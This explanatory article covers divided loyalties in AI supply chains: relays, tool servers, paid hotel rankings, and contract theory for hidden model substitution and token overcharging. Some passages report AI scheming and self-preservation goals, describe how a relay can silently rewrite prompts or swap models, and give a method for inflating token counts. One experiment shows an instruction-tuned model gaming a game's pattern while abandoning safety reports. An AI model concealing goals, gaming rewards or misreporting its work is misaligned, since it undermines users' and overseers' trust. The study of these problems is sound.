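# Divided loyalties in AI supply chains: tools, data and models that also serve other parties

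## The parts of an AI system and whom they answer to

An AI supply chain consists of the separately supplied parts from which a firm builds an AI product and the organisations that supply them. The parts include models, datasets, tools that a model can call, and services that resell access to a model. Each supplier answers to other parties, such as owners, customers, advertisers or a government. A part has a divided loyalty when the interests of one of these parties conflict with those of the person who relies on the finished product. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a supplier can have such a conflict for years and still serve its customers well.

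In machine learning, a single organisation, often a single researcher, used to collect the data, choose the model, train it and test it, according to *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025). Over the last two decades, developers began to rely on others for data work, using open datasets such as ImageNet and paid labelling services such as Mechanical Turk. Over the same period, they learned to adapt models that others had trained, and after 2022 general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini made it cheap to build on somebody else's system. Hopkins and colleagues regard the change as healthy because specialised suppliers cut costs, but it also puts more companies between users and the answers they receive.

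### Principals and agents

In economics, a principal is the person or organisation for whom somebody does a piece of work and whose interests should govern it. An agent is whoever does the work. The term "AI agent" has a narrower meaning: a model that plans and acts through tools. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give the example of a traveller as principal and travel-booking software as agent. A component is any separately supplied part of an AI system, and the deployer is the firm that puts a model into a product and writes its standing instructions.

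Delegation goes wrong mainly because the principal cannot see enough. Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe and so cannot pay for directly, such as whether the software compared forty hotels or took the first it found. Hidden information is a fact that the agent knows and the principal does not, such as the commission on each room. If buyers cannot tell good suppliers from bad before they choose, the bad ones can undercut the good, a problem known as adverse selection. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply hidden action and hidden information to AI agents and add that users may not know they depend on third-party products and data at all, a difficulty that employers rarely have with human employees.

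### One hotel request, part by part

Suppose a traveller types "book me a hotel" into an assistant. Five parts may handle the request, and a different company may supply each.

| Part | Supplier | Who pays the supplier | What the supplier can change | What the traveller can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Deployer | Subscribers, advertisers | Standing instructions, connected tools, choice of model | The app and its answer |
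| Relay (optional) | Reseller of model access | Deployer | Instructions, model, answer, reported usage | Usually nothing |
| Model | Model maker | Deployer or relay | Training, version | At most a name |
| Tool server | Hotel group, booking site or a vendor | Hotels, directly or through commission | Tool descriptions, results | Perhaps the tool's name and a request for confirmation |
| Data source | Booking site, hotel or publisher | Hotels, advertisers | Which hotels appear, in what order, at what price | Whatever the model repeats |

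The deployer is the only firm the traveller knowingly deals with. It writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request and that the user does not normally see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) raises the possibility that such secret instructions conflict with the user's, and describes a model specification that ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A deployer may also earn money from the other side of the transaction. Minor Hotels, the group behind Anantara and NH Hotels, runs advertising campaigns in ChatGPT alongside its own app there, according to TravelWires' *Minor Hotels Launches App in ChatGPT for Its 12 Brands*.

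Some deployers buy access to a model directly from its maker. Others go through a relay, also called a router or gateway, which passes requests to a model provider and returns the answers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that relays attract customers with lower prices, convenient payment and access in regions where a model is otherwise unavailable. *KeyPooling* (2026), a measurement study of relays, estimates that one of them, OpenRouter, carried about 2% of the world's language-model tokens (the units of text providers use to measure usage) in May 2026.

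A relay can read and change requests and responses even when connections are encrypted, because the client's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the provider. The relay can therefore rewrite instructions, pick another model or edit the answer, and it controls the model name and token count reported to the customer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that tool inputs and outputs also pass through the relay in readable form, and that the receiving software cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Much of this power has ordinary uses, such as converting formats, reusing stored responses and switching to fallback models that the customer has accepted. Wu and colleagues therefore caution that a difference from the official service does not by itself establish a breach of terms.

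A relay may also have a second business selling the text it carries. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), a customer who opts in to logging gives the company a perpetual licence to sell the logged text in anonymised form. If that customer is a deployer, the deployer makes this choice even though the traveller may have written the text.

The model usually comes from yet another firm. Gabison and Xian observe that sellers of AI agents mostly get their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones. The assistant's software calls the model in a loop in which it gives the model a list of available tools, runs the tool calls that the model returns, and feeds back the results. The model's maker influences the assistant through training, which shapes what the model tends to recommend, and through its power to replace one version with the next.

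Several of the hotel tools now on offer reach the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a service that offers tools to AI agents. The assistant's software first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool expects. The model reads those descriptions together with the user's request and chooses a tool, and the software sends the call. In a sample published with the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the software calls a tool named "search" with the single argument "otters". The server returns a result, and the software adds it to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes more.

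So the server's supplier writes both the tool's description, which affects whether the model picks the tool, and the result, which affects what the model tells the user. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person should be able to refuse a call, and client software should validate results before the model reads them. The software must also distrust a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. But validation against a declared format can confirm only that a price is a number, for example, and cannot reveal that the server left out a cheaper room. The list of tools may also change, so a deployer's review at installation may not cover the tools offered later.

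Hotels and booking sites have been quick to supply these servers. The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026) reports that Booking.com and Expedia were already inside ChatGPT when the year began. The hotel group Accor followed in January with an app that shows rooms in the chat and sends the guest to Accor's own platform to book. A technology company, HyperGuest, built the Minor Hotels app. DirectBooker, which connects hotel chains to ChatGPT and Claude, calls itself "supplier-aligned", meaning aligned with the hotels. Many such apps stop before payment, as those of Radisson and Motel 6 did when Constantin (2026) described them in *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*. One exception is the Rio in Las Vegas, which takes both the booking and the payment inside ChatGPT, according to Lodging Magazine's *Rio Las Vegas Launches AI-Powered Hotel Booking*. All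 these tools work for a seller of rooms or for an intermediary that sellers pay.

The tool in turn draws on listings whose order already depends partly on what hotels pay. Booking.com states in *How we work* (2025) that hotels pay it a commission after the stay, and that the size of the commission and the speed of payment can influence a hotel's place in the default ranking. Expedia says in *How our sort order works* that when two properties have similar offers, it may rank the one that pays it more higher. The practice predates AI. MoneySavingExpert (2019) checked 14 booking sites and found that eight considered commercial factors in their results.

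A traveller may see less in a chat than on the website. On the website, an "Ad" badge marks a paid placement, and anyone can re-sort the list by price. In a chat, the badge appears only if the server passes it on and the model repeats it. The same problem arises when an assistant reads web pages. The travel site The Points Guy prints a notice above Genter's *My experience connecting Gondola to ChatGPT for personalized travel planning* (2026) that credit-card partners pay the site and that this may affect where their products appear. A model that summarises the article can easily omit the notice.

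### Own business, outside money, intruders and mistakes

Suppose the assistant recommends a room at €190 when a comparable one was available at €150. That recommendation could have several quite different causes.

A supplier may have favoured its own business, which need not involve an outside party. One example is a relay that sells access to an expensive model, serves a cheap one and keeps the difference. Expedia's sort order is a milder and more arguable example. It depends partly on how competitive a hotel's prices and availability are on Expedia compared with other sites. A hotel that sells the same room for less elsewhere could therefore rank lower, even though a thrifty traveller would want to know about the cheaper offer. Expedia presents this factor as a way to surface competitive offers, but it can also protect Expedia's sales.

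A third party may also have paid the supplier. Commission is a simple example. Expedia's Accelerator programme is a more direct one, because it lets hotels temporarily raise their payments in exchange for better visibility among similar properties. In these cases the motive comes from outside the supplier and would end if the payments stopped.

An outsider may also have taken over the part, in which case the supplier gains nothing and may itself be a victim. Wu and colleagues point to a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a piece of relay software, that could expose the credentials the software holds even when the operator intends to forward every request correctly. A supplier with no conflicting interest can therefore deliver a part that serves an outsider. Disclosure rules and contract terms may restrain a supplier that acts for itself or for a fee, but they do not restrain an intruder.

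Some failures are unintentional. Booking.com says that changes to a hotel's description can take a few hours to appear, and that an obviously wrong price occasionally gets through. In tests for Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), ChatGPT at first denied that it could use the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps, which the testers had already connected. Each app worked after more prompting. A competitor of those three companies would benefit from such a failure, but the tests showed no evidence of a motive.

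A single bad answer, then, is weak evidence of its cause. Many answers are better evidence, because careless mistakes should help and hurt the traveller about equally often, whereas a conflict of interest should skew them towards whoever benefits. The inference can still be wrong, since a model trained on a lot of text about large hotel chains may name them too often without anyone having paid for it. A supplier also has less reason to look for errors that earn it money, so an accidental bias in its favour may persist.

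### The chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues describe a supply chain as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of components and E is the set of arrows between them. An arrow runs from a parent to a component that depends directly on it. A component's ancestors are all the components from which it can be reached by following arrows. Hopkins and colleagues analyze only models and datasets, but the same kind of graph can also include relays and tool servers.

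For the hotel request, one path runs from training data to model to relay to assistant, and another runs from listings to tool server to assistant. The assistant has two parents, the relay and the tool server. Its five ancestors are those two, the model, the training data and the listings.

A firm usually signs contracts with the suppliers it buys from, so contracts tend to follow single arrows. If a different company owns each part, the deployer has contracts with the owners of two of the five components its assistant depends on. The traveller deals only with the deployer, and so has a contract with one company out of six. A party's exposure grows with the number of its ancestors (all its direct and indirect suppliers), but its contracts grow only with the number of its parents (the direct ones). If a second relay were added behind the first, the traveller would depend on seven companies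 and still have one contract. If a relay quietly swaps the model, the traveller has no agreement with the relay to invoke.

Some real chains depart from this pattern. One company may own several parts. Expedia, for example, runs both a tool and the listings behind it. A traveller who books through Booking.com enters a contract with the hotel, at the far end of the chain, but that contract covers the room and not how it came to be listed first. OpenRouter requires its customers to accept each model maker's terms, which ties them directly to a company two steps away in the chain. This tie mostly burdens the customer. A model maker can change its terms, continued use counts as consent, and OpenRouter disclaims liability if a maker's acts degrade or modify a model. What the customer can demand of the maker depends on the maker's own terms.

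Knowledge of the chain also decreases with distance. The owner of a component typically knows its parents and perhaps its grandparents, and Hopkins and colleagues call links among more distant ancestors "hidden interactions". For instance, a booking site's pages could be in the model's training data while the same site supplies the listings. The company would then influence the answer in two ways, and the deployer would know of only one. Some changes to an ancestor also leave the deployer with no remedy except to switch vendors. In the longer preprint of the same work, Hopkins and colleagues warn that growing chains may concentrate market power in a few companies at the top, which would make switching harder.

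The graph may not exist until a request arrives. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) notes that each party generally sees and controls only the components it manages. It also notes that AI agents increasingly assemble the chain as they work, by finding and calling services that suit the task. An agent making a booking, for example, can leave its deployer dependent on a supplier that the deployer has no contract with and has never contacted.

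## Economic theory of an agent paid by several parties

A company that supplies a hotel-booking tool has to please the hotels that pay it commission, the deployer, who can disconnect the tool, and travellers, who can book elsewhere. Economists call this common agency, where several principals try to influence one agent at the same time. They developed the theory with brokers, contractors and regulated firms in mind, but it also helps to identify when a supplier with divided loyalties will still serve the person who relies on it.

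### Several principals and one agent

Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) sets out the standard model. Each principal announces how much it will pay the agent for each possible outcome, without consulting the others. The agent adds up the offers and chooses an action, or declines to take part. The principals cannot see the action, which affects only the odds of each outcome, but they all see the outcome and pay what they offered for it.

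Whatever action the agent takes, the principals together pay the least that would have induced it. Any principal can design its own offer to cancel the others' offers and put a different total in their place, so if a cheaper total would induce the same action, one of them would already have switched to it.

The action itself may still be a poor one for the principals as a group. Bernheim and Whinston show that principals can reach their jointly best action without cooperating if the agent does not mind risk, has no preference among actions, or already prefers the action they want. Otherwise, competition between the principals generally leaves them worse off than cooperation would. Where the action is a level of effort, the usual failure is free riding, because each principal weighs only its share of the gain against the whole extra cost. Suppose three hotels would each gain 10 if the tool's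 supplier checked its listings more carefully, but this would take 12 in extra pay. The improvement is worth buying because the hotels would gain 30 in total, but none of them pays for it because the cost exceeds its own gain.

"Best" in these results means best for the parties that make offers. A traveller who pays the tool's supplier nothing has no weight in the calculation, so the hotels could get what they want at the lowest cost while the traveller gets a bad room. Under this theory, travellers are protected only if somebody, such as the deployer, makes the supplier's income depend on how well the travellers do.

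The model also leaves out bribes, because a briber has no recognised power to set the agent's pay and must bargain for influence. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) discuss kickbacks in a companion paper, where they compare a policymaker open to influence to someone auctioning off a decision. The offers themselves are even harder to predict. Feng (2026) explains in *Decomposing Common Agency* that each principal's best offer depends on its rivals' offers, since the agent compares them. An offer that the agent never accepts can still deter a rival from changing its terms. An auditor who looked only at the commissions that hotels paid could therefore miss part of what shaped a tool's results.

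### Commissions paid to an adviser

A booking tool resembles an adviser more than a contractor, since it recommends and the customer decides. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, study two firms, A and B, that compete by offering an adviser commissions of f_A and f_B on each sale. The customer does not know which product suits her. The adviser has private information, which the model summarises as a probability q that A is the better match. The adviser also gains an amount w if the customer buys the product that suits her. This "concern for suitability" can stand for a fine avoided, future business kept or simple professional conscience. The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

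q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w.

With equal commissions the cutoff is one half, and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit. If w is 20, B pays 12 and A pays nothing, the cutoff rises to 0.8, so the adviser recommends B even when it thinks A has a 75% chance of being better. If w fell to 12, the adviser would recommend A only when certain that A was better.

Bias depends on the difference between the commissions and on how much the adviser cares about suitability. If the two firms have the same costs, they end up offering the same commission and the advice is unbiased, however little the adviser cares. An adviser who cares less about suitability collects larger commissions from both. If one firm has lower costs, it can pay more and gets more recommendations. Inderst and Ottaviani regard some of this bias as useful, because it steers customers towards the firm that can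 supply them more cheaply.

Disclosure reduces commissions in this model because customers who can see a commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product. A firm that raises a hidden commission, by contrast, gains sales without cutting its price. Disclosure also reduces the low-cost firm's commission by more than its rival's, which moves sales towards the higher-cost firm. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that this shift makes the market less efficient when advisers care a lot about whether the product suits the customer, and more efficient when they care little. According to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

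The case against disclosure depends on strong assumptions: that customers expect hidden commissions and discount the advice correctly, that they would not buy without advice, and that the adviser always prefers selling one of the products to selling neither. The first looks doubtful for AI products because, as Stocker and Lehr pointed out, users may not know that a third party is involved. A traveller who thinks the answer is neutral will not discount it. Efficiency in the model also need not benefit customers, since the firms set prices that absorb everything customers expect to gain.

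### A commission of 12 and a loss of 10

A simpler example, with fixed prices and no uncertainty about which hotel is better, shows what a deployer or regulator can do about a commission. Hotel A is worth 100 to the traveller and hotel B is worth 90. B pays the tool's supplier a commission of 12, and A pays nothing. The supplier otherwise earns a share s of the traveller's value. It therefore gets 100s if it picks A and 90s + 12 if it picks B, and it chooses A only if

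10s ≥ 12.

No share up to 1 achieves this. With a commission of 4, the supplier chooses A once s reaches 0.4.

Contract theorists call this kind of payment a linear contract. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain that an agent who receives the whole reward and bears the cost of its own actions picks the action that creates the most value overall. They suggest paying AI agents for performance instead of per token or by subscription, which could also help buyers who cannot see which model a supplier uses. But their basic model has one principal and no outside payer. In the traveller's case, the commission exceeds the traveller's entire loss from the wrong choice, so even receiving the full reward would not lead the agent to choose correctly.

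Paying a share can also cost more than it saves. At s = 0.4 the traveller gets the better hotel but gives up 40 of its 100 in value, leaving her with 60. Without the share she would have stayed in B and kept 90. A bonus of 4 for choosing the better hotel would be much cheaper, but somebody would have to know which hotel was better, and a traveller who knew that would have little need for the tool. Paying more is most promising when the commission is small compared with the harm from a bad choice and someone can measure the result. If B were worth only 50, a commission of 12 would require a share of 0.24.

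A penalty makes up for a low share. If the supplier faces a fine F and an inspector detects a biased choice with probability d, the condition becomes

10s + dF ≥ 12.

The table gives the smallest expected penalty, dF, that makes the supplier choose A.

| Commission from B | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

With a commission of 12 and a share of 0.2, a fine of 20 is enough if the inspector catches half of all biased choices. If the inspector catches one in a hundred, the fine must be 1,000. A small tool supplier may not have 1,000 to lose, and the standard model that Dütting and colleagues describe does not allow negative payments. The penalty must then come from a deposit, a court judgment or the loss of future business. Inderst and Ottaviani note, for example, that various US states require mortgage brokers to post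 a bond or maintain a minimum net worth. Where none of these is large enough, the deployer has to check more often.

The checks must also distinguish bias from honest error. If an inspector wrongly penalises an honest choice with probability e, the supplier risks a fine whichever hotel it picks, so deterrence depends on the difference d − e. If inspectors catch half of all biased choices, wrongly fining 30% of honest ones would raise the required fine from 20 to 50. Earlier examples such as stale listings and malfunctioning apps suggest such mistakes would be common.

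A ban on commissions, like the legal rules against secret ones, reduces the 12 to zero, so any positive share is then enough. This is the natural remedy when the commission is larger than the traveller's loss. But someone still has to check compliance, because the parties can hide payments, and a ban doesn't affect a supplier that owns hotel B and earns the 12 as profit on the room. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a ban would also remove the benefit of commissions, which is that they make advice respond to differences in cost. Competition could be an alternative, because if hotel A also paid 12, the supplier would choose A for any positive share. But a small independent hotel may be unable to match a large chain's commission.

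Disclosure helps in this example only if travellers act on it. Suppose the tool reveals the commission and half of all travellers then reject a recommendation of B. If they book A through the same tool, the supplier loses little by recommending B first, and would still need a share of 1.2, which is impossible, to recommend A. If they book elsewhere, the supplier risks its whole fee, and the required share drops to about 0.11. So disclosure works much better when travellers can easily switch to another assistant.

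### Collusion between the checker and the supplier

Detection depends on a checker, who may gain from ignoring a problem. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analyses an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The principal cannot observe the agent's effort. The supervisor learns something about it but may not report honestly to the principal. In one example, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the goods arrived.

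If everyone can see everyone else's contracts, the principal can solve this problem cheaply. It pays the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and bases the worker's pay on the report. This fails if the worker and the engineer can make secret deals. The worker gains from a clean report and can share the gain with the engineer, so the two will agree on whichever report brings them the most money in total. In Tirole's example, the inspection then becomes worthless, and the principal would not hire an engineer.

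Suppose a deployer pays a reviewer a flat fee to test booking tools, and a bad report would cost one supplier 20 in lost business. The supplier would pay up to 20 to suppress the report, and the reviewer would lose nothing by accepting. A bonus of 20 for each documented fault would remove the joint gain from such a deal. With a larger bonus, the two could profit by staging a fault and splitting the bonus.

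The result holds only if the supervisor can falsify or withhold evidence and can exchange favours with the agent without the principal's knowledge. Tirole expects most of these favours to be non-monetary. He also argues that long relationships help collusion, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and rotate their inspectors. The loss is smaller when the principal has some independent sign of quality and can tie the supervisor's pay to it. For a booking tool, that sign could be the prices of comparable rooms on other sites. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the theory to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A reviewer bribed this way would skip the tests and so have no incriminating results to hide.

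Tirole shows that when a contractor signs an unrestricted subcontract after the main contract, it can cause the same loss of information as a secret payment. A deployer faces a similar risk when it buys from a relay and lets it choose its own model provider. The relay may know that the provider's service is poor, but it has little reason to report this if the two share the savings. Tirole therefore finds that principals have good reason to restrict subcontracts, and he cites US government procurement rules that did so.

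### Whether the theory applies to AI models

All three theories assume an agent that responds to income, or at least to rewards, but a language model has no income. When a hotel pays a commission of 12, the money goes to a company whose staff decide how to rank hotels, describe tools and train models. Agency theory applies to that company as it does to any broker.

The model follows a policy, a learned rule for turning inputs into actions. Training rewards shape this policy and may reflect the supplier's commercial interests. If the deployer raised the supplier's share enough to outweigh the commission, the supplier could change its ranking formula the same day, but a model that had learned to favour B would continue to do so until the supplier retrained it, changed its instructions or filtered its answers. A model trained to maximise completed bookings might also favour B without any commission,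 because B's page is more persuasive. Payments, bans and fines therefore act on the supplier, and they improve the answers only if the supplier responds by changing the model's training or instructions, or by filtering its answers.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the economic theory of agency to systems in which one AI model assigns tasks to others and combines their results. They argue that such systems meet both conditions for an agency problem. The supervising model does not see everything in its subordinates' contexts or internal computations, and reading all of it would defeat the purpose of delegating. The subordinates may also have different goals, as suggested by experiments on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the principal's. The researchers class a model's secret work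 against its principal as hidden action, and its concealment of its goals to gain trust as adverse selection. They want designers to borrow remedies from economics, such as screening, audits and reputation systems.

The theory assumes a rational maximiser, but models may not maximise anything consistently. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption may suit AI agents better than people, because developers train the agents to optimise objective functions. This reply is not fully convincing, because training a model on one objective does not ensure that it will pursue whatever payoff a principal offers later. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that reward signals in training have not prevented models from developing goals of self-preservation, and that it is unclear what a contract with a model would be. These difficulties affect divided loyalties in supply chains less than they affect scheming,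 because a supplier can have a conflicting interest even if its model has no goals of its own.

Engineers can build a response to incentives into the way a model generates text. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies Bernheim and Whinston's framework to a model that must satisfy several goals. It treats each goal as a principal that assigns incentives to the possible next pieces of text. The software multiplies each candidate's original probability by exp(Y/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Y is the candidate's total incentive, and τ sets how closely the model keeps to its original behaviour. With only two candidates, equally likely at first, an incentive larger by τ raises one candidate's probability to about 73%. Because an algorithm adds these incentives as numbers while the model writes, the method does not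 test whether a model would respond to a commission it read about in its instructions.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested a model in a text game where it could either answer an easy question for a reward or pay to reveal a hidden danger that threatened another agent. Malenfant scripted the other agent's behaviour and varied the cost k of revealing the danger and the share α of the team's reward that the tested model received. Revealing the danger always benefited the team, but benefited the tested model only if α exceeded 0.35 + k. At a cost of 0.10, for example, the model needed a share above 0.45 to benefit.

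Over 3,015 decisions per model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this prediction closely. It never paid when its share was just below the threshold and always paid when its share was just above it. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost the same way. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of cases where paying reduced its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so poor arithmetic does not explain the result. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized the other agent's safety.

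When Malenfant let models play the whole game without a scripted partner, Fable 5 did respond to cost. It revealed the danger 55.6% of the time when doing so was free, but only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. The objection that models do not reliably respond to incentives therefore holds for some models and settings. Where it holds, divided loyalties may also be less of a problem, since a model that ignores a bonus for good service might ignore a commission too. However, the rewards were points in a game about safety, and a model might be less scrupulous when the other party risks only a slightly worse hotel.

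Incentives can also work through repeated selection, without the model weighing any payoff. Malenfant tested this on Muse Spark 1.1 using GEPA, which rewrites a model's instructions and favours versions that score well. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model almost stopped paying to reveal dangers. The new instructions exploited the fact that the most attractive option in this game was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when the least attractive option became the dangerous one. A supplier that tunes a booking model on travellers' ratings could have a similar problem if the model learned to earn high ratings without comparing hotels. The share s would then reward the rating, which may have little to do with whether the traveller got the better room.

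## Payment contracts when the supplier's choice of model is hidden

A deployer that buys access to a model usually pays a fixed price per token and sees only the text that comes back. The supplier decides which model writes the text and how long the model works on it. Because the deployer cannot observe these choices, they are hidden actions, and the supplier can profit from them without any outside sponsor. Several researchers have tried to remove this incentive by changing what the deployer pays for.

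### Billing by the token

In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out that suppliers paid per token can gain from wordy answers, while suppliers paid by subscription can gain from settling for lower quality. They cite a decline in how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model began to set its own thinking time, and its default effort was changed to a middle setting. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen regard this as a case of a supplier raising its profit at users' expense. But the changes were also meant to make answers faster, so the episode is better evidence that a supplier can reduce effort on its own than of its motive for doing so.

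A supplier can also bill for tokens that the model never produced, because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The supplier could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

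One defence is to make suppliers disclose how probable each token was, since odd ways of dividing the text into tokens would then look implausible. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible division is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest supplier can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers describe a way to do this, which splits a few tokens, checks whether the model could have produced the result, and reports the true count if it could not. They tested it on 600 chat prompts with a small Llama model, at a setting that produces unusually varied text. The overcharge reached 11.2% under the loosest of three standards of plausibility and 0.28% under the strictest.

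Competition can make the problem worse. A supplier that advertises a price 20% below its rival's and inflates the count by 25% earns as much per answer as the rival and attracts more customers.

Charging by the character would remove the incentive to miscount tokens, because buyers can count characters themselves. A supplier could keep its average profit margin by setting the price per character at its token price times its average number of tokens per character, although the margin would vary between answers. But suppliers would still earn more from long answers, and buyers would pay the same per character whether the model was cheap or strong. Model substitution, which means serving a different and usually cheaper model than the one sold, is therefore the harder problem. Only measurements of suppliers' services can establish how often they act on these incentives.

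### Paying for results

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a healthcare provider that buys summaries of medical notes and wants the most advanced model to write them. Under token pricing, the supplier could send some of the notes to a cheaper model, and the buyer would attribute any poor summaries to the randomness of model output. The paper proposes that the buyer pay according to an automated score instead. The buyer announces a payment for each possible score, the supplier picks a model, and an evaluator scores the answer. The buyer never learns which model wrote a given answer, but must know how often each model gets each score.

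The simplest version has two scores, pass and fail. Suppose the strong model costs the supplier c_H per answer and passes with probability p, while the cheap one costs c_L and passes with probability q. The buyer pays t for a pass and nothing for a failure. The supplier prefers the strong model if tp − c_H is at least tq − c_L, which means that

t ≥ (c_H − c_L) / (p − q).

Suppose a supplier's stronger model costs 3 per answer and has a pass rate of 80%, while its weaker model costs 1 and has a pass rate of 60%. To get the supplier to use the stronger model, the buyer must pay 10 for each answer that passes. The buyer then pays 8 on average for an answer that costs 3 to produce, and it pays the extra 5 because it can't see which model the supplier used. If the pass rates were 90% and 80%, the payment per pass would double to 20, even though the task is easier. Saig and colleagues found this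 pattern when they calculated contracts for three sizes of the CodeLlama model. A set of 974 entry-level programming problems required higher payments than a harder set of 164, because the models' pass rates were closer together on the easier set.

The payment rule works like a statistical test of whether the strong model wrote the answer. In the example, the test wrongly passes the cheap model 60% of the time and wrongly fails the strong one 20% of the time. Saig and colleagues prove that the smallest possible maximum payment is b/(1 − R), where b is the difference in cost between the models and R is the sum of the two error rates for the best available test. In the example, this is 2/(1 − 0.8), which is again 10. The result extends to any number of models and scores if R is calculated for the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

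Buyers rarely know a supplier's costs, but they only need an upper limit on b. In the programming calculations, using such a limit raised the required payment by about 15%. Saig and colleagues also used 80 conversation prompts, with answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base amount for the middle ones and a bonus for the highest. All these results come from recorded benchmark scores, and the contracts were not tested on actual suppliers.

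Dütting and colleagues note that the best payment schedule for a given set of success rates sometimes pays less for a better result, and that small errors in estimating those rates can stop it from working well. A fixed percentage of the value is simpler but can earn the buyer less: in one of their examples, at most 3, compared with 3.5 from the best schedule. Under a broad range of assumptions, a percentage gives the best guaranteed outcome when the supplier may have options that the buyer doesn't know about. A deployer that buys from a relay usually faces that uncertainty.

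### A share of the value

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a supplier that chooses both a model and the number of tokens to spend on a task. The buyer sees only the quality of the result, q, measured as the percentage of answers that are correct, and gives the supplier a share α of its value. If the supplier spends x tokens, the quality is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

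M is the highest quality the model can reach, and k is how quickly quality approaches M as tokens are added. Each extra token raises quality, but by less than the one before. If each token costs the supplier c, in the same units as quality, the supplier's payoff is αq − cx.

The supplier keeps adding tokens until the last one earns exactly what it costs, which happens when αMk·e^(−kx) = c. Writing τ for c/(Mk), the solution is

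x = (1/k) ln(α/τ).

The supplier does no work if its share α is below the activation threshold τ, because even the first token would cost it more than it earns. Above τ, quality is M(1 − τ/α) and the buyer keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). A larger share therefore leads the supplier to put in more effort but leaves the buyer a smaller fraction of the result. For a single model, the buyer does best at α = √τ, where it keeps M(1 − √τ)².

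Suppose the cheap model has M = 60 and τ = 0.04, the strong one has M = 80 and τ = 0.09, and k is 0.002 for both. A token from the strong model then costs three times as much as one from the cheap model. The best share for the cheap model is 0.2, at which the supplier uses about 805 tokens, quality is 48 and the buyer keeps 38.4. The best share for the strong model is 0.3, which would give a quality of 56 and leave the buyer 39.2.

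But the buyer cannot specify the model, so the supplier picks the one that earns it more profit. Its profit from each model is M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)], which at a share of 0.3 is still higher for the cheap one.

| Supplier's share | Profit with cheap model | Profit with strong model | Supplier's choice | Quality | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.74 | 3.05 | Cheap | 48 | 38.4 |
| 0.3 | 10.76 | 8.13 | Cheap | 52 | 36.4 |
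| 0.6 | 27.10 | 27.14 | Strong | 68 | 27.2 |

The supplier switches to the strong model at a share of about 0.60. That would leave the buyer with only 27.2, so it does better to offer 0.2 and accept the cheap model. The hidden choice costs the buyer just 0.8, the difference between 39.2 and 38.4. The two parties together lose more, because the strong model with an efficient number of tokens would create a value of 55.5 after token costs, compared with 44.1 under the buyer's best contract. If the supplier had switched at a share of 0.3 or less, the buyer would have offered 0.3 and obtained the strong model.

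Adding a fixed fee does not help, because the supplier receives it whichever model it runs. In theory, the supplier could instead pay the buyer 55.5 in advance and keep the full value of the result, and it would then choose the strong model and the efficient number of tokens. Sreenivas and Larson acknowledge that this amounts to selling the buyer's business to the supplier and is not always realistic. They also show that a constant cost of checking quality leaves the best share unchanged, although in this example the buyer would abandon the contract if a check cost more than 38.4.

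### Calibration and learning experiments

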